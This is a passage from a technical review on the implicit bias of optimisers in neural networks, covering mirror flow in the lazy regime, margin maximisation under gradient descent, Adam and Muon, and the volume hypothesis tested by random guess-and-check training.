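Theorem 9 describes the result for networks with absolute-value units, |w·x − b|, in place of ReLU units. Each weight moves by at most order 1/n, so training is as lazy as before, but different potentials now lead to different functions. For one-dimensional inputs, the change h minimises

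∫ D_φ(h″(x)/(2p(x)), 0) · p(x) dx

among all changes that fit the data, where D_φ is the Bregman divergence of φ.

The argument of D_φ is the scaled change in an output weight. A unit |x − b| has a kink at b, where its slope rises by 2. Let c(b) be n times the change in output weight for the units whose kinks are near b. The changes of all the units add up to h(x) = ∫ c(b)|x − b|p(b) db. Differentiating twice gives h″(x) = 2c(x)p(x), so c(x) = h″(x)/(2p(x)). The integral therefore sums D_φ over the changes in all the output weights.

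In this expression, p determines where curvature is penalised most, and φ determines how much more a sharp bend is penalised than a gentle one. Suppose the kinks are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so p = 1/2, and the slope must rise by 1 to fit the data. The function can have a curvature of 1 over a length of 1, or 4 over a length of 1/4. With φ(x) = x², the penalties are 0.5 and 2, so the sharp bend is penalised 4 times as much. With φ(x) = x⁴ + x², they are 1 and 34. The second potential therefore produces functions with gentler bends.

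Potentials close to the ℓ1 norm have the opposite tendency. Liang and Montúfar minimised the functional directly for φ(x) = |x|^p + 0.1x² and found that, as p approaches 1, the solution increasingly resembles straight lines joining the data points. This parallels the sparse solutions of linear models, since a curve with a few sharp bends needs large changes in only a few hidden units. Such a potential would probably do well when the true function has corners and badly when it is smooth, which would be the kind of match between geometry and data that the second claim describes. The experiments compared the shapes of the learned curves and did not test this prediction.

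The theorem requires φ to contain a sufficiently large multiple of x², though in experiments an equal share of x² was enough. Scaled hypentropy with a small parameter β resembles the ℓ1 norm, so its functional should favour sharp bends. The trained networks instead approached the solution for |x|³, which favours even curvature. The theorem covers only large β, and Liang and Montúfar did not explain the result. Mirror flow divides the gradient by φ″. Multiplying by φ″ instead would lead to exactly this solution, so an implementation error is one possible cause.

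Scaled potentials are a theoretical device, and practitioners have no obvious reason to make the potential depend on network width. But they show that small movements do not make optimisers equivalent unless the potential is also approximately quadratic at the scale of those movements.

### Optimisers outside the theorem

The potentials in the CIFAR-10 experiments do not meet this condition. At zero, the second derivative of an ℓp potential is zero when p is above 2 and infinite when p is below 2. Among the ℓp potentials, Theorem 2 therefore applies only to p = 2, so it does not contradict the accuracy differences that Azizan and colleagues found with ResNet-18. Their network was also far from the lazy regime, since its weights moved far from their initial values.

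The exclusion does not prove that ℓp potentials would keep their effect in a very wide network. In practice these potentials are centred at zero, while the weights start at random non-zero values. Liang and Montúfar extended Theorem 2 to smooth potentials centred at zero, provided the initial thresholds are bounded. This works because the output weights of a wide network all start near zero, where φ″ is nearly the same for each of them. But for p = 10, φ″ is 9|x|⁸, so moving a weight by a given tiny amount is penalised 256 times as heavily if it starts at 0.02 as if it starts at 0.01. These differences might average out over many hidden units, but whether they do can't be determined from the theorem.

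Adam and sign descent are outside the theorem for a different reason. They rescale each weight's gradient, so their steps do not become equivalent to gradient descent steps even when the weights move very little. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, analysed infinitely wide networks trained with a broad family of such optimisers and proved that Adam also has a regime in which the hidden units learn no features. In that regime, however, the equation for how the network's predictions evolve is nonlinear for Adam but linear for SGD, so the two need not learn the same function.

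The optimiser can also determine which regime a network is in. Yang and Littwin considered very wide networks that are scaled in the default way of common software and trained at the largest stable learning rate. Such a network is lazy with SGD but learns features with Adam, if one ignores Adam's stability constant. They suggested that this difference may contribute to Adam's success. Comparing the two optimisers on the same wide network may therefore mean comparing two regimes.

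*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that infinitely wide models usually perform worse than ordinary networks because of the optimiser. Common infinite-width theories describe SGD, while the best finite networks use optimisers such as Adam. The usual explanation is instead that infinitely wide models cannot learn features. The paper constructs an infinite-width model that keeps its features fixed but uses Adam-like training, and reports that the gap disappears. If this holds more generally, the choice of optimiser can affect performance even without feature learning.

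The theorem is also limited to two layers, squared loss and infinitely small steps. Liang and Montúfar noted that the implicit bias of deep nonlinear networks is an open problem even for ordinary gradient descent. Classification adds another difficulty because the weights never stop growing under the logistic loss. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* notes that with infinitely long training the weights eventually leave the lazy regime, however large they were at the start. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* studies this kind of feature learning under mirror flow.

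### Successful networks are rarely lazy

Chizat and colleagues widened two standard architectures and trained each on CIFAR-10 both normally and in the lazy regime, using an output scale so large that training was effectively linear. The wide ResNet reached 91.0% test accuracy with normal training and 56.7% in the lazy regime. The wide VGG-11 reached 89.7% and 61.7%, respectively.

These gaps arose partly because the lazy networks failed to fit the data. They reached only 55.0% and 61.0% accuracy on the training set, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which some directions train extremely slowly. They cited another linearised network, with a specially designed architecture, that reached 77.4% accuracy. Still, lazy training clearly does not explain the standard networks' accuracy.

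A network can also be very wide without being lazy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that hidden units keep learning in other infinite-width limits, and that networks in these limits can outperform lazy ones. The potentials covered by Theorem 2 could still lead to different functions in those limits, because the weights may move too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

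### Consequences for the first claim

The first claim, that optimisers with different geometries reach different test errors, does not hold for all overparameterised networks. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the outputs of two trained networks converge at any given input. If the sign of the output determines the predicted class, the share of new inputs on which the two networks disagree goes to zero, unless the limiting output is exactly zero for a noticeable share of inputs. Their test errors then converge as well, whatever the data distribution.

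This can also happen in linear models. In the Gaussian-mixture example with 100 training examples and 1000 weights, the SGD solution had a squared length of about 0.079, so a typical weight was about 0.009. At that size, cosh(x) is almost exactly quadratic, so a linear model trained with it would have nearly the same test error as one trained with SGD. Akhtiamov and Hassibi found a large difference because they compared the squared ℓ2 norm with the ℓ1 norm, which does not become quadratic at any scale.

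The theorem is of little use for predicting how large a difference to expect in networks of realistic size. It describes the limit of infinite width but not how quickly a network approaches it, and Liang and Montúfar left that rate to future work. Their experiments agree closely with the theorem at a few thousand hidden units, but only for curves through a handful of points. An image classifier must fit far more training examples, so its weights may have to move much further at the same width.

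## Second view, continued: which solution each optimiser approaches after long training

Training a classifier for a long time leads to the opposite extreme from the lazy regime. The weights grow without limit, and the potential's shape far from zero is what matters. Theorems from 2024 to 2026 describe the direction in which a deep network's weights eventually grow under many optimisers. This direction depends on the geometry, but the theorems do not give the test error.

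### Why only the direction matters

The symbol θ stands for all the weights of a network, and f(x; θ) is the network's output on an input x. An example x with label y of +1 or −1 has the score y f(x; θ), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The exponential loss L(θ) is the sum of e^(−score) over the training examples.

The theorems cover homogeneous networks, for which f(x; cθ) = c^H f(x; θ) for every positive c. In a ReLU network without biases or skip connections, H is the number of layers. If such a network has three layers and gives an example a score of 1, doubling all the weights raises the score to 8 and cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.0003. As in linear classification, the weights therefore grow without limit once every training example has a positive score, and only their direction affects the predicted class.

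For such a network, the margin in a given norm is

γ(θ) = (smallest score)/‖θ‖^H.

Finding the direction with the largest margin is equivalent to solving

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to every training score being at least 1.

This problem is convex for a linear model but not for a deep network, where the theorems establish only that training approaches a KKT point. At a KKT point, the gradient of ½‖θ‖² is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the scores, and only examples with a score of exactly 1 contribute. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that gradient flow on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point for the ℓ2 norm.

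### A conserved balance between layers

In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Montúfar extended this result to mirror flow in May 2026. Their proof uses the quantity

Q(θ) = θ·∇ψ(θ) − ψ(θ),

which equals the Bregman divergence D(0, θ) up to a constant. For gradient descent, Q is ½‖θ‖². For hypentropy, it is the sum of √(θᵢ² + λ) over the weights, where the parameter λ controls how rounded the potential is near zero.

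Mirror flow changes the transformed weights ∇ψ(θ) at the rate −∇L(θ). It follows that

dQ/dt = −θ·∇L(θ).

If the potential is a sum over layers, the same formula holds for each layer separately. Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c doesn't change the network's output or loss, so θ·∇L has the same value in every layer. Q therefore grows at the same rate in every layer, and the difference in Q between any two layers stays constant.

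For gradient descent, this is the known result that the difference between the squared norms of two adjacent layers stays constant. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible by comparison, and the layers end up equally large when measured by Q.

### The margin that mirror flow increases

Suppose that, for large weights, the potential grows roughly like the α-th power of the weights. Then α is 2 for gradient descent, p for an ℓp potential and 1 for hypentropy. The number (αQ)^(1/α) grows in proportion to the weights, so it can replace the norm in the margin:

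γ_Q(θ) = (smallest score)/(αQ(θ))^(H/α).

For gradient descent this is the ordinary ℓ2 margin. The proof uses a soft version, which replaces the smallest score with log(1/L). With n training examples, the two numerators differ by at most log n. For 200 examples that is 5.3, which is negligible once the scores are large.

Jacobs and Montúfar proved that the soft margin never decreases once the loss falls below 1, at which point the model already classifies every training example correctly. Their proof has three steps.

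1. Homogeneity implies that θ·∇f = H f. The growth rate dQ/dt is therefore H times the sum of e^(−score) × score, which is at least H L log(1/L).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and a mild condition on the potential, the loss falls at a rate of at least (dQ/dt)²/(αQ).
3. Dividing this rate by L log(1/L) and using step 1 gives at least (H/α)(dQ/dt)/Q.

The quantity in step 3 is the relative growth rate of log(1/L), the numerator of the soft margin. This rate is at least as large as the relative growth rate of the denominator, so the soft margin cannot fall. The loss also goes to zero and Q to infinity, so the soft and exact margins converge to the same value.

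### Different potentials with the same limit

The theorem about growth does not identify the end point, because a margin can keep rising without approaching its maximum. To identify the end point, Jacobs and Montúfar considered smoothed ℓp potentials, which add λθᵢ²/2 to |θᵢ|^p/p for each weight θᵢ. They proved that for p ≥ 2, the weights approach the direction of a KKT point of the ℓp minimum-norm problem. More precisely, the theorem is about limit points, which are directions the weights keep returning to ever more closely.

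For hypentropy, the norm is ℓ1. The proof replaces each weight θᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and trains u and v by gradient flow, which is equivalent to hypentropy mirror flow on θ. The older theorem then applies to u and v. The gap between |uᵢ| and |vᵢ| shrinks to zero relative to their size, so uᵢ² + vᵢ² approaches 2|θᵢ|, and a small ℓ2 norm of u and v means a small ℓ1 norm of θ. Neither proof covers p strictly between 1 and 2, so they leave out the potentials with p = 1.1 and p = 1.5 used in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

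The parameter λ does not appear in either limiting problem. Pesme and colleagues had explained why in the linear case. They rescaled the level sets of a potential to the same size and followed their shape as the level went to infinity. The horizon function is the norm whose unit ball has the limiting shape.

For hypentropy with two weights and λ = 1, we can measure the shape of a level set of Q by the ratio of its extent along the diagonal to its extent along an axis. This ratio is 1 for a circle and 0.707 for the diamond-shaped unit ball of the ℓ1 norm. For level sets that cross the axis at 0.2, 1.73 and 100, the ratios are 0.998, 0.913 and 0.714. The potential is therefore approximately Euclidean for small weights and resembles the ℓ1 norm for large ones. The level sets approach the same diamond shape for any positive λ, but λ affects how long training takes to get there.

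Training with the potential |x|³ + x² therefore becomes equivalent to gradient descent in a very wide lazy network. After long enough training of a classifier, however, the cubic part determines the limiting problem, because the potential's horizon function is a multiple of the ℓ3 norm.

### Few active neurons or many

The effect of α is easiest to see in a two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). Dividing aⱼ by a positive number and multiplying wⱼ by it changes nothing in the output, so the function depends on the neuron's direction and on its strength sⱼ = |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, with the norm taken as ℓα. For a given strength, |aⱼ|^α + ‖wⱼ‖^α is smallest when the two sizes are equal, as the balance between layers also requires in the limit. Each is then √sⱼ, and the sum is 2sⱼ^(α/2). Minimising the ℓα norm of all the weights thus amounts to minimising

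s₁^(α/2) + s₂^(α/2) + …

subject to the same constraints on the training scores.

Suppose the data require a total strength of 1 in a single direction, and any number of neurons can share that strength equally. The table gives the cost.

| Neurons sharing the direction | α = 1 (hypentropy) | α = 2 (gradient descent) | α = 3 (smoothed ℓ3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

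The smallest-norm solution uses one neuron when α = 1 and all of them when α = 3. Gradient descent does not favour any particular number of neurons.

The training dynamics lead to the same preferences. Take one training input, x = 1, and two active neurons. Both weights of the first neuron start at 1 and both weights of the second at 2, so the first supplies 20% of the output. Under gradient flow, all the weights grow by the same factor, and the first neuron's share stays at 20%. With the potential |x|³/3, the weights grow by the same amount. When the larger weights reach 20, the smaller ones reach 19, and the first neuron's share is 47%. Under hypentropy with a small λ, the reciprocals of the weights fall by the same amount. When the larger weights reach 20, the smaller ones have only reached 1.8, and the first neuron's share is below 1%.

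Jacobs and Montúfar tested the prediction with a teacher network of three neurons, which labelled 200 points on a circle. They trained student networks with 100 hidden neurons on these labels until the loss was below 10⁻⁵⁰. To get there, they had to increase the step size as the loss fell. The table shows the margins, averaged over six runs and multiplied by 10⁵.

| Optimiser | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ3 margin |
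|---|---|---|---|
| Hypentropy | 3.31 | 27.6 | 45.5 |
| Gradient descent | 0.183 | 29.4 | 134 |
| Smoothed ℓ3 | 0.119 | 29.1 | 176 |

Each optimiser reached the largest margin in its own norm. Hypentropy concentrated the weight on a few neurons that pointed in the teacher's directions. The smoothed ℓ3 potential also found these directions but kept all the neurons active, while gradient descent spread the weight more widely. A three-layer student gave the same ranking of margins.

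The values in the ℓ2 column differ by only about 6% from top to bottom, even though the ℓ1 margins differ by a factor of 28. This may be because, as in the example above, moving strength between neurons that share a direction carries no penalty when α = 2. The three students may therefore compute more similar functions than their weights suggest. Jacobs and Montúfar reported margins and weights for this experiment but no test errors.

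### Steepest descent, Adam and Muon

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved parallel results for steepest descent with infinitely small steps in any norm. They showed that the soft margin in that norm never decreases once the loss is below 1, and that every limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point for the same norm. The paper's first version covered only norms whose square is smooth, which excluded coordinate descent (the ℓ1 norm) and sign descent (the ℓ∞ norm). The current version includes both.

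Momentum complicates the analysis because the optimiser follows an average of past gradients. Gronich and Vardi addressed this case in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (February 2026). They required the learning rates to sum to infinity over time but shrink faster than t^(1/H − 1), which is 1/√t for a two-layer network.

The threshold is t^(1/H − 1) because, at that learning rate, the weights could grow like t^(1/H) and the scores like t. The gradients would then shrink by a constant factor in each unit of time, and a running average would always lag behind them. If the learning rate falls faster, the gradients eventually change so slowly relative to their size that the average matches the current gradient wherever that gradient is significant.

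Under these conditions, and if the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, the limits are KKT points for the following norms.

| Optimiser | Norm in the limiting problem | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | ℓ2 | infinitely small steps |
| Mirror flow, smoothed ℓp | ℓp, for p ≥ 2 | infinitely small steps |
| Mirror flow, hypentropy | ℓ1 | infinitely small steps |
| Steepest descent | its own norm | infinitely small steps |
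| Muon with momentum | largest spectral norm of any layer | smooth network, decaying learning rate |
| Adam | ℓ∞ | as for Muon, and no stability constant |

Practitioners often use Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. Gronich and Vardi proved that this combination has its own limiting norm, which is the larger of two numbers. The first is the largest absolute value among Adam's weights. The second is the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base learning rate to Muon's. Changing this ratio changes the problem whose solution the weights approach, so the training geometry depends on a tuning choice.

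Requiring a smooth network excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. For ReLU networks, the proof also requires the gradients to stabilise, which in practice means that each unit must eventually stay either on or off for each training example. This did not appear to happen when Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images, but the margins still behaved as predicted for both kinds of unit. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest ℓ∞ margins.

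As in linear models, Adam's stability constant can eventually cause it to switch from increasing the ℓ∞ margin to increasing the ℓ2 margin. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a pair of MNIST digits with the usual constant of 10⁻⁸. The ℓ∞ margin rose at first, then fell while the ℓ2 margin slowly increased. The second phase began only when the loss was below 10⁻⁷, long after training and test accuracy had stopped changing, so the ℓ∞ result better describes runs of ordinary length.

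### A KKT point can have a poor margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a small example in which gradient flow approaches a KKT point that does not have the largest margin. The training inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and the network has two ReLU neurons. At the start of training, the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither.

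The second neuron then receives no gradient and never changes. The first must fit both examples alone, so its input weights turn towards (0, 1), the only direction that fits both equally well. When scaled to give scores of 1, it has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, for a total squared norm of 8. If each neuron fitted one example instead, a total squared norm of 3.9 would be enough, and the margin would be about twice as large. Standard random initialisation produces this kind of starting point with a fixed positive probability.

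The solution that gradient flow approaches is not even a local optimum, because using the idle neuron slightly would lower the norm. The solution's norm can also be arbitrarily far above the minimum. For example, replacing 1/4 with 0.01 makes the squared norms 200 and 4.

This problem does not arise in some networks. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the largest ℓ2 margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is at least a local optimum if every training example gives every hidden neuron a nonzero input.

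One problem can also have several KKT points. In the example of neurons sharing a direction, an equal split among any number of them is a KKT point for the ℓ1 norm. If 100 neurons start with identical weights, hypentropy mirror flow keeps them identical and ends with the equal split, whose ℓ1 margin is 100 times smaller than that of a single neuron. The limiting norm is therefore not enough to predict the solution, because the starting weights can still determine which KKT point training approaches, unlike in linear classification.

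### The norm measures weights, not functions

The equal split also shows why networks with very different weights can have the same test error. One neuron with both weights equal to 1 computes max(0, x). One hundred neurons with all weights equal to 0.1 together compute the same function, so they classify every new input the same way.

Conversely, the same norm on the weights can favour different functions in different architectures. Vardi and colleagues discuss this for linear networks, whose layers multiply together into a single weight vector β. In a fully connected network, minimising the ℓ2 norm of all the weights minimises the ℓ2 norm of β. In a two-layer diagonal network, where each input passes through its own pair of weights, doing so minimises the ℓ1 norm of β instead. If training reaches those minima, gradient descent on the diagonal network favours the same solutions as hypentropy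 on an ordinary linear model.

### From a KKT point to a test error

The linear theory of Akhtiamov and Hassibi gives the test error of a minimum-norm solution. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) give a corresponding result for gradient flow on one kind of network, a two-layer leaky ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained. Leaky ReLU units multiply negative inputs by a fixed slope between 0 and 1 and leave positive inputs unchanged.

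They assumed that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. If the slope is 1/2 and the n training inputs have equal length, the squared length of an input must be at least 24n times the largest inner product between two inputs. Under this assumption, every KKT point has a linear decision boundary, however wide the network is and wherever training starts. The boundary is perpendicular to a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and the largest weight is at most 4.8 times the smallest.

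All KKT points therefore classify new inputs much like a simple average of the examples, so it no longer matters which of them has the largest margin. Frei and colleagues proved that when the data form nearly perpendicular clusters and some labels are randomly flipped, the network fits even the wrong labels and still has a test error close to the rate of flipped labels. The proof requires further conditions on the clusters.

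Near-perpendicularity is demanding. For 100 isotropic Gaussian examples and a slope of 1/2, it requires on the order of 100 million input dimensions. The result also covers only the ℓ2 norm, so comparing two optimisers in this way would require a similar analysis of the KKT points for a second norm.

An experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues gives reason to doubt that margins alone would explain a difference in test error. They labelled Gaussian inputs with a sparse two-layer teacher and trained wider students with coordinate descent, gradient descent and sign descent. Since the ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights, they expected coordinate descent to generalise best and sign descent worst. More of the coordinate descent runs reached high test accuracy, but these were not always the runs with the larger ℓ1 margins.

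They also trained some students with gradient descent until they classified every training example correctly, then switched to coordinate descent. This improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Switching to sign descent left accuracy similar or slightly worse. Tsilivis and colleagues concluded that larger margins were unlikely to be the sole cause of better generalisation here, and that the early stage of training played an important role. The margin theorems apply only after that stage. Jacobs and Montúfar leave open how well their maximum-margin solutions generalise, and Gronich and Vardi leave open when an informed choice of optimiser would improve generalisation.

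## Third view: architecture and data matter more than the optimiser

The limiting norm matters for test error only if the solutions that fit the training data differ enough in how well they generalise. Supporters of the third view doubt that they do. They argue that the architecture and the data already favour functions that generalise, and that the optimiser makes a small adjustment. Some have tested this by replacing gradient-based training with random guessing.

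### Guessing weights until they fit

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) trains image classifiers by a method called guess and check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, checks whether the network labels all the training images correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. The method uses no gradients, so it has no training geometry.

Chiang and colleagues gave LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. This network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet networks with randomly guessed weights that fit the training images reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more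 of the weight space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any training method would find weights that generalise well.

They compared only networks with similar training loss after normalising the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the starting weights also handicapped SGD. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the labels are right, and SGD stops improving. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller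 weights did not help guessing, because rescaling a layer does not change the classes that a ReLU network predicts.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. These networks already fit the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. At this sample size, SGD therefore reaches solutions that generalise much better than typical ones.

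Widening the networks improved generalisation with SGD but made little difference with guessing. Adding layers worsened generalisation with guessing, and either worsened it or left it unchanged with SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attributed the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

### Larger training sets

Guessing quickly becomes too slow as the amount of data grows. A random labelling of 32 images into two classes is right about once in four billion tries, so tests with more data need an indirect method.

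The outputs of very wide networks with random weights approximately follow a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) conditioned this distribution on the training labels instead of drawing random weights until a network happened to fit them. They trained a fully connected network a million times on 10,000 MNIST images to separate even from odd digits, and drew a million samples from the matching Gaussian process. They then recorded how each trained network and each sample labelled 100 test images.

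There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results for both SGD and random sampling. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures and for optimisers such as Adam, and concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' bias towards good solutions.

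They conceded that smaller differences remain and depend on the optimiser and its settings. With Adagrad, a relative of Adam, changing the loss from squared error to cross-entropy raised the error from 1.53% to 2.63%, a larger difference than that between SGD and random sampling. Four very different potentials also all gave about 99% accuracy or more on MNIST, so close agreement there is weak evidence about harder data.

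Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by studying networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They used a random walk, run for up to 27 days, that flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk avoids combinations it has visited often, so it can reach very rare networks.

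The table shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images, alongside the average test accuracy after gradient-based training. All numbers are percentages and are for the smallest of the three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient-based | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
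| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

For every architecture, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's influence grows with the training set. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes for larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, that study found that typical solutions often generalised as well as those from highly tuned SGD, although in one case this stopped being true once the networks were wide enough.

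The trend is not entirely clear. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap widened in four of the twelve comparisons. In the table, the ratio of the random networks' errors to the trained networks' errors on MNIST rose from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gradient-based training used a version of Adam adapted to binary weights, so the experiment doesn't compare one training geometry with another.

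Two other studies support the volume hypothesis in limited settings. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that the most common solutions of a small network on a two-dimensional spiral dataset had very high test accuracy, and that this accuracy rose with depth. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that networks trained to generalise badly occupied smaller volumes around their final weights than normally trained ones.

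### Why a random fit can generalise at all

Random interpolating solutions of a linear model generalise badly. Suppose we draw each weight in the Gaussian-mixture example (one informative coordinate, 100 training examples and 1000 weights) from a normal distribution with variance 1/1000, and keep only the solutions that fit every label exactly. Each of these equals the SGD solution plus a random vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. The random vector has a squared length of about 0.9, compared with 0.079 for the SGD solution. It adds noise but no signal, which raises the test error from 0.155 to about 0.39.

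Neural networks can do better because many weight settings compute the same function, and more settings compute a simple function than a complex one. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assumed that a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels, and asked how likely a wider "student" network with random weights is to compute the same function as the teacher.

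Suppose the inputs have 784 pixels, the teacher has 10 hidden units, the student has 1000, and every weight takes one of 256 values. The student copies the teacher if ten of its units have the teacher's weights and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units can be anything. Copying therefore fixes only 8,840 of the student's 785,000 weights, so the probability p that the student copies the teacher is at least 256^(−8840).

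Guess and check needs at most 1/p tries on average, so it effectively chooses from about 1/p networks. A standard argument shows that about log(1/p)/ε training examples are enough to get the test error below ε. For ε = 0.1 this is about 490,000 examples, whereas a bound that counts all possible students requires 44 million. The theorem explains why unused neurons do little harm, but its guarantee requires far more data than the 60,000 images of MNIST.

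In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so they let each copied weight vary within a small interval and proved that the output barely changes. Strongly negative biases keep the extra neurons inactive. If a teacher of width w and depth d explains the data, a random student of width W and depth D that interpolates n training examples has a test error of at most order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

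Madhow and Wang also allowed an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. If the corrupted share is ε, the guaranteed error for a network W units wide is of order Wε. For a network 1000 units wide, the guarantee is therefore informative only if well under one label in 1000 is corrupted. They acknowledged that no one could use this learning rule in practice.

None of these theorems rules out large differences between optimisers. They describe random draws, but an optimiser can consistently find solutions that a random draw almost never would. For example, exactly sparse solutions have zero volume when weights are continuous, yet ℓ1-SMD tends towards them.

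### Wide and deep factorisations

The clearest theoretical reply to the volume hypothesis concerns matrix factorisation. The model is a product of matrices, and the task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. The model's width is the inner dimension of the product, and its depth is the number of factors. Recovery is possible when the true matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few patterns.

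In June 2025, theorists proved that guess and check generalises worse in this model as the width grows, the first known case in which random guessing is provably worse than gradient descent. They also proved that guess and check generalises better as the depth grows, and their experiments showed both trends. The results cover factorisations with and without nonlinear activations.

A short calculation makes both effects plausible for linear factorisations. Each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum of random terms, one for each unit of width. By the central limit theorem, the entries of a very wide product, suitably scaled, behave like independent normal variables, so fitting the observed entries doesn't help predict the missing ones. With many factors, the largest singular value of the product comes to dominate the others. For 2 × 2 matrices with standard normal entries, each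 additional factor roughly halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one. After ten factors the ratio is typically around 1/1000, so the product is nearly rank one before it is fitted to any data.

Even here, the architecture can supply a strong bias, but only if the network is deep, and the bias helps only if the true matrix has the right structure. The failure at large width need not carry over to image classifiers, because a very wide ReLU network with random weights still gives similar images similar outputs. Its training labels therefore carry information about new images, as the results of Mingard and colleagues illustrate.

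### An architecture with its own geometry

The architecture can also change the effective geometry of the optimiser. The standard example is the diagonal linear network, which computes w·x with each weight written as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Training adjusts u and v by gradient flow.

Consider one coordinate, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w. The chain rule gives

du/dt = −2ug and dv/dt = 2vg.

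One of the two shrinks by the same factor as the other grows, so the product uv stays constant. If both start at a, then uv = a² throughout. The weight w itself changes at the rate −4(u² + v²)g. Since (u² + v²)² = w² + 4u²v², this becomes

dw/dt = −4√(w² + 4a⁴) · g.

This is mirror flow on w with a potential whose curvature is 1/(4√(w² + 4a⁴)), which is the curvature of hypentropy up to a constant factor. The potential changes from Euclidean to ℓ1-like as the size of the weights rises past about 2a². Plain gradient descent on u and v is therefore biased towards sparse solutions when a is small, although nothing in the optimiser favours sparsity.

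The table shows the size of the effect for the training point from the first section, with input (1/2, 3/2) and target 1. It gives the solution that gradient flow reaches from different starting values, and the ratio w₂/w₁. The last column gives the same ratio for mirror flow on u and v with the ℓ3 potential.

| Starting value a | Gradient flow: (w₁, w₂) | Gradient flow: w₂/w₁ | ℓ3 mirror flow: w₂/w₁ |
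|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.198, 0.601) | 3.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | (0.038, 0.654) | 17.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | (0.002, 0.666) | 355 | 8.6 |

With the same optimiser and data, reducing a from 1 to 0.1 changes the label that the network trained by gradient flow gives to the new input (2, −1/2). The network learns a solution close to the ℓ2 solution at a = 1 and close to the ℓ1 solution at a = 0.01.

This is good evidence that one cannot infer a network's bias from the optimiser alone, because the architecture changes which solution each potential favours. But the optimiser still matters, since the last column shows that different potentials favour different solutions in the same network. With the potential |u|³/3, u and v change at the rates −g and g, so their sum stays at 2a and w changes at the rate −4ag. That is ordinary gradient flow on w, and it continues until u or v reaches zero. As a approaches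 zero, the ratio w₂/w₁ approaches 9, the value for the ℓ1.5 solution, while under gradient flow on u and v it grows without limit.

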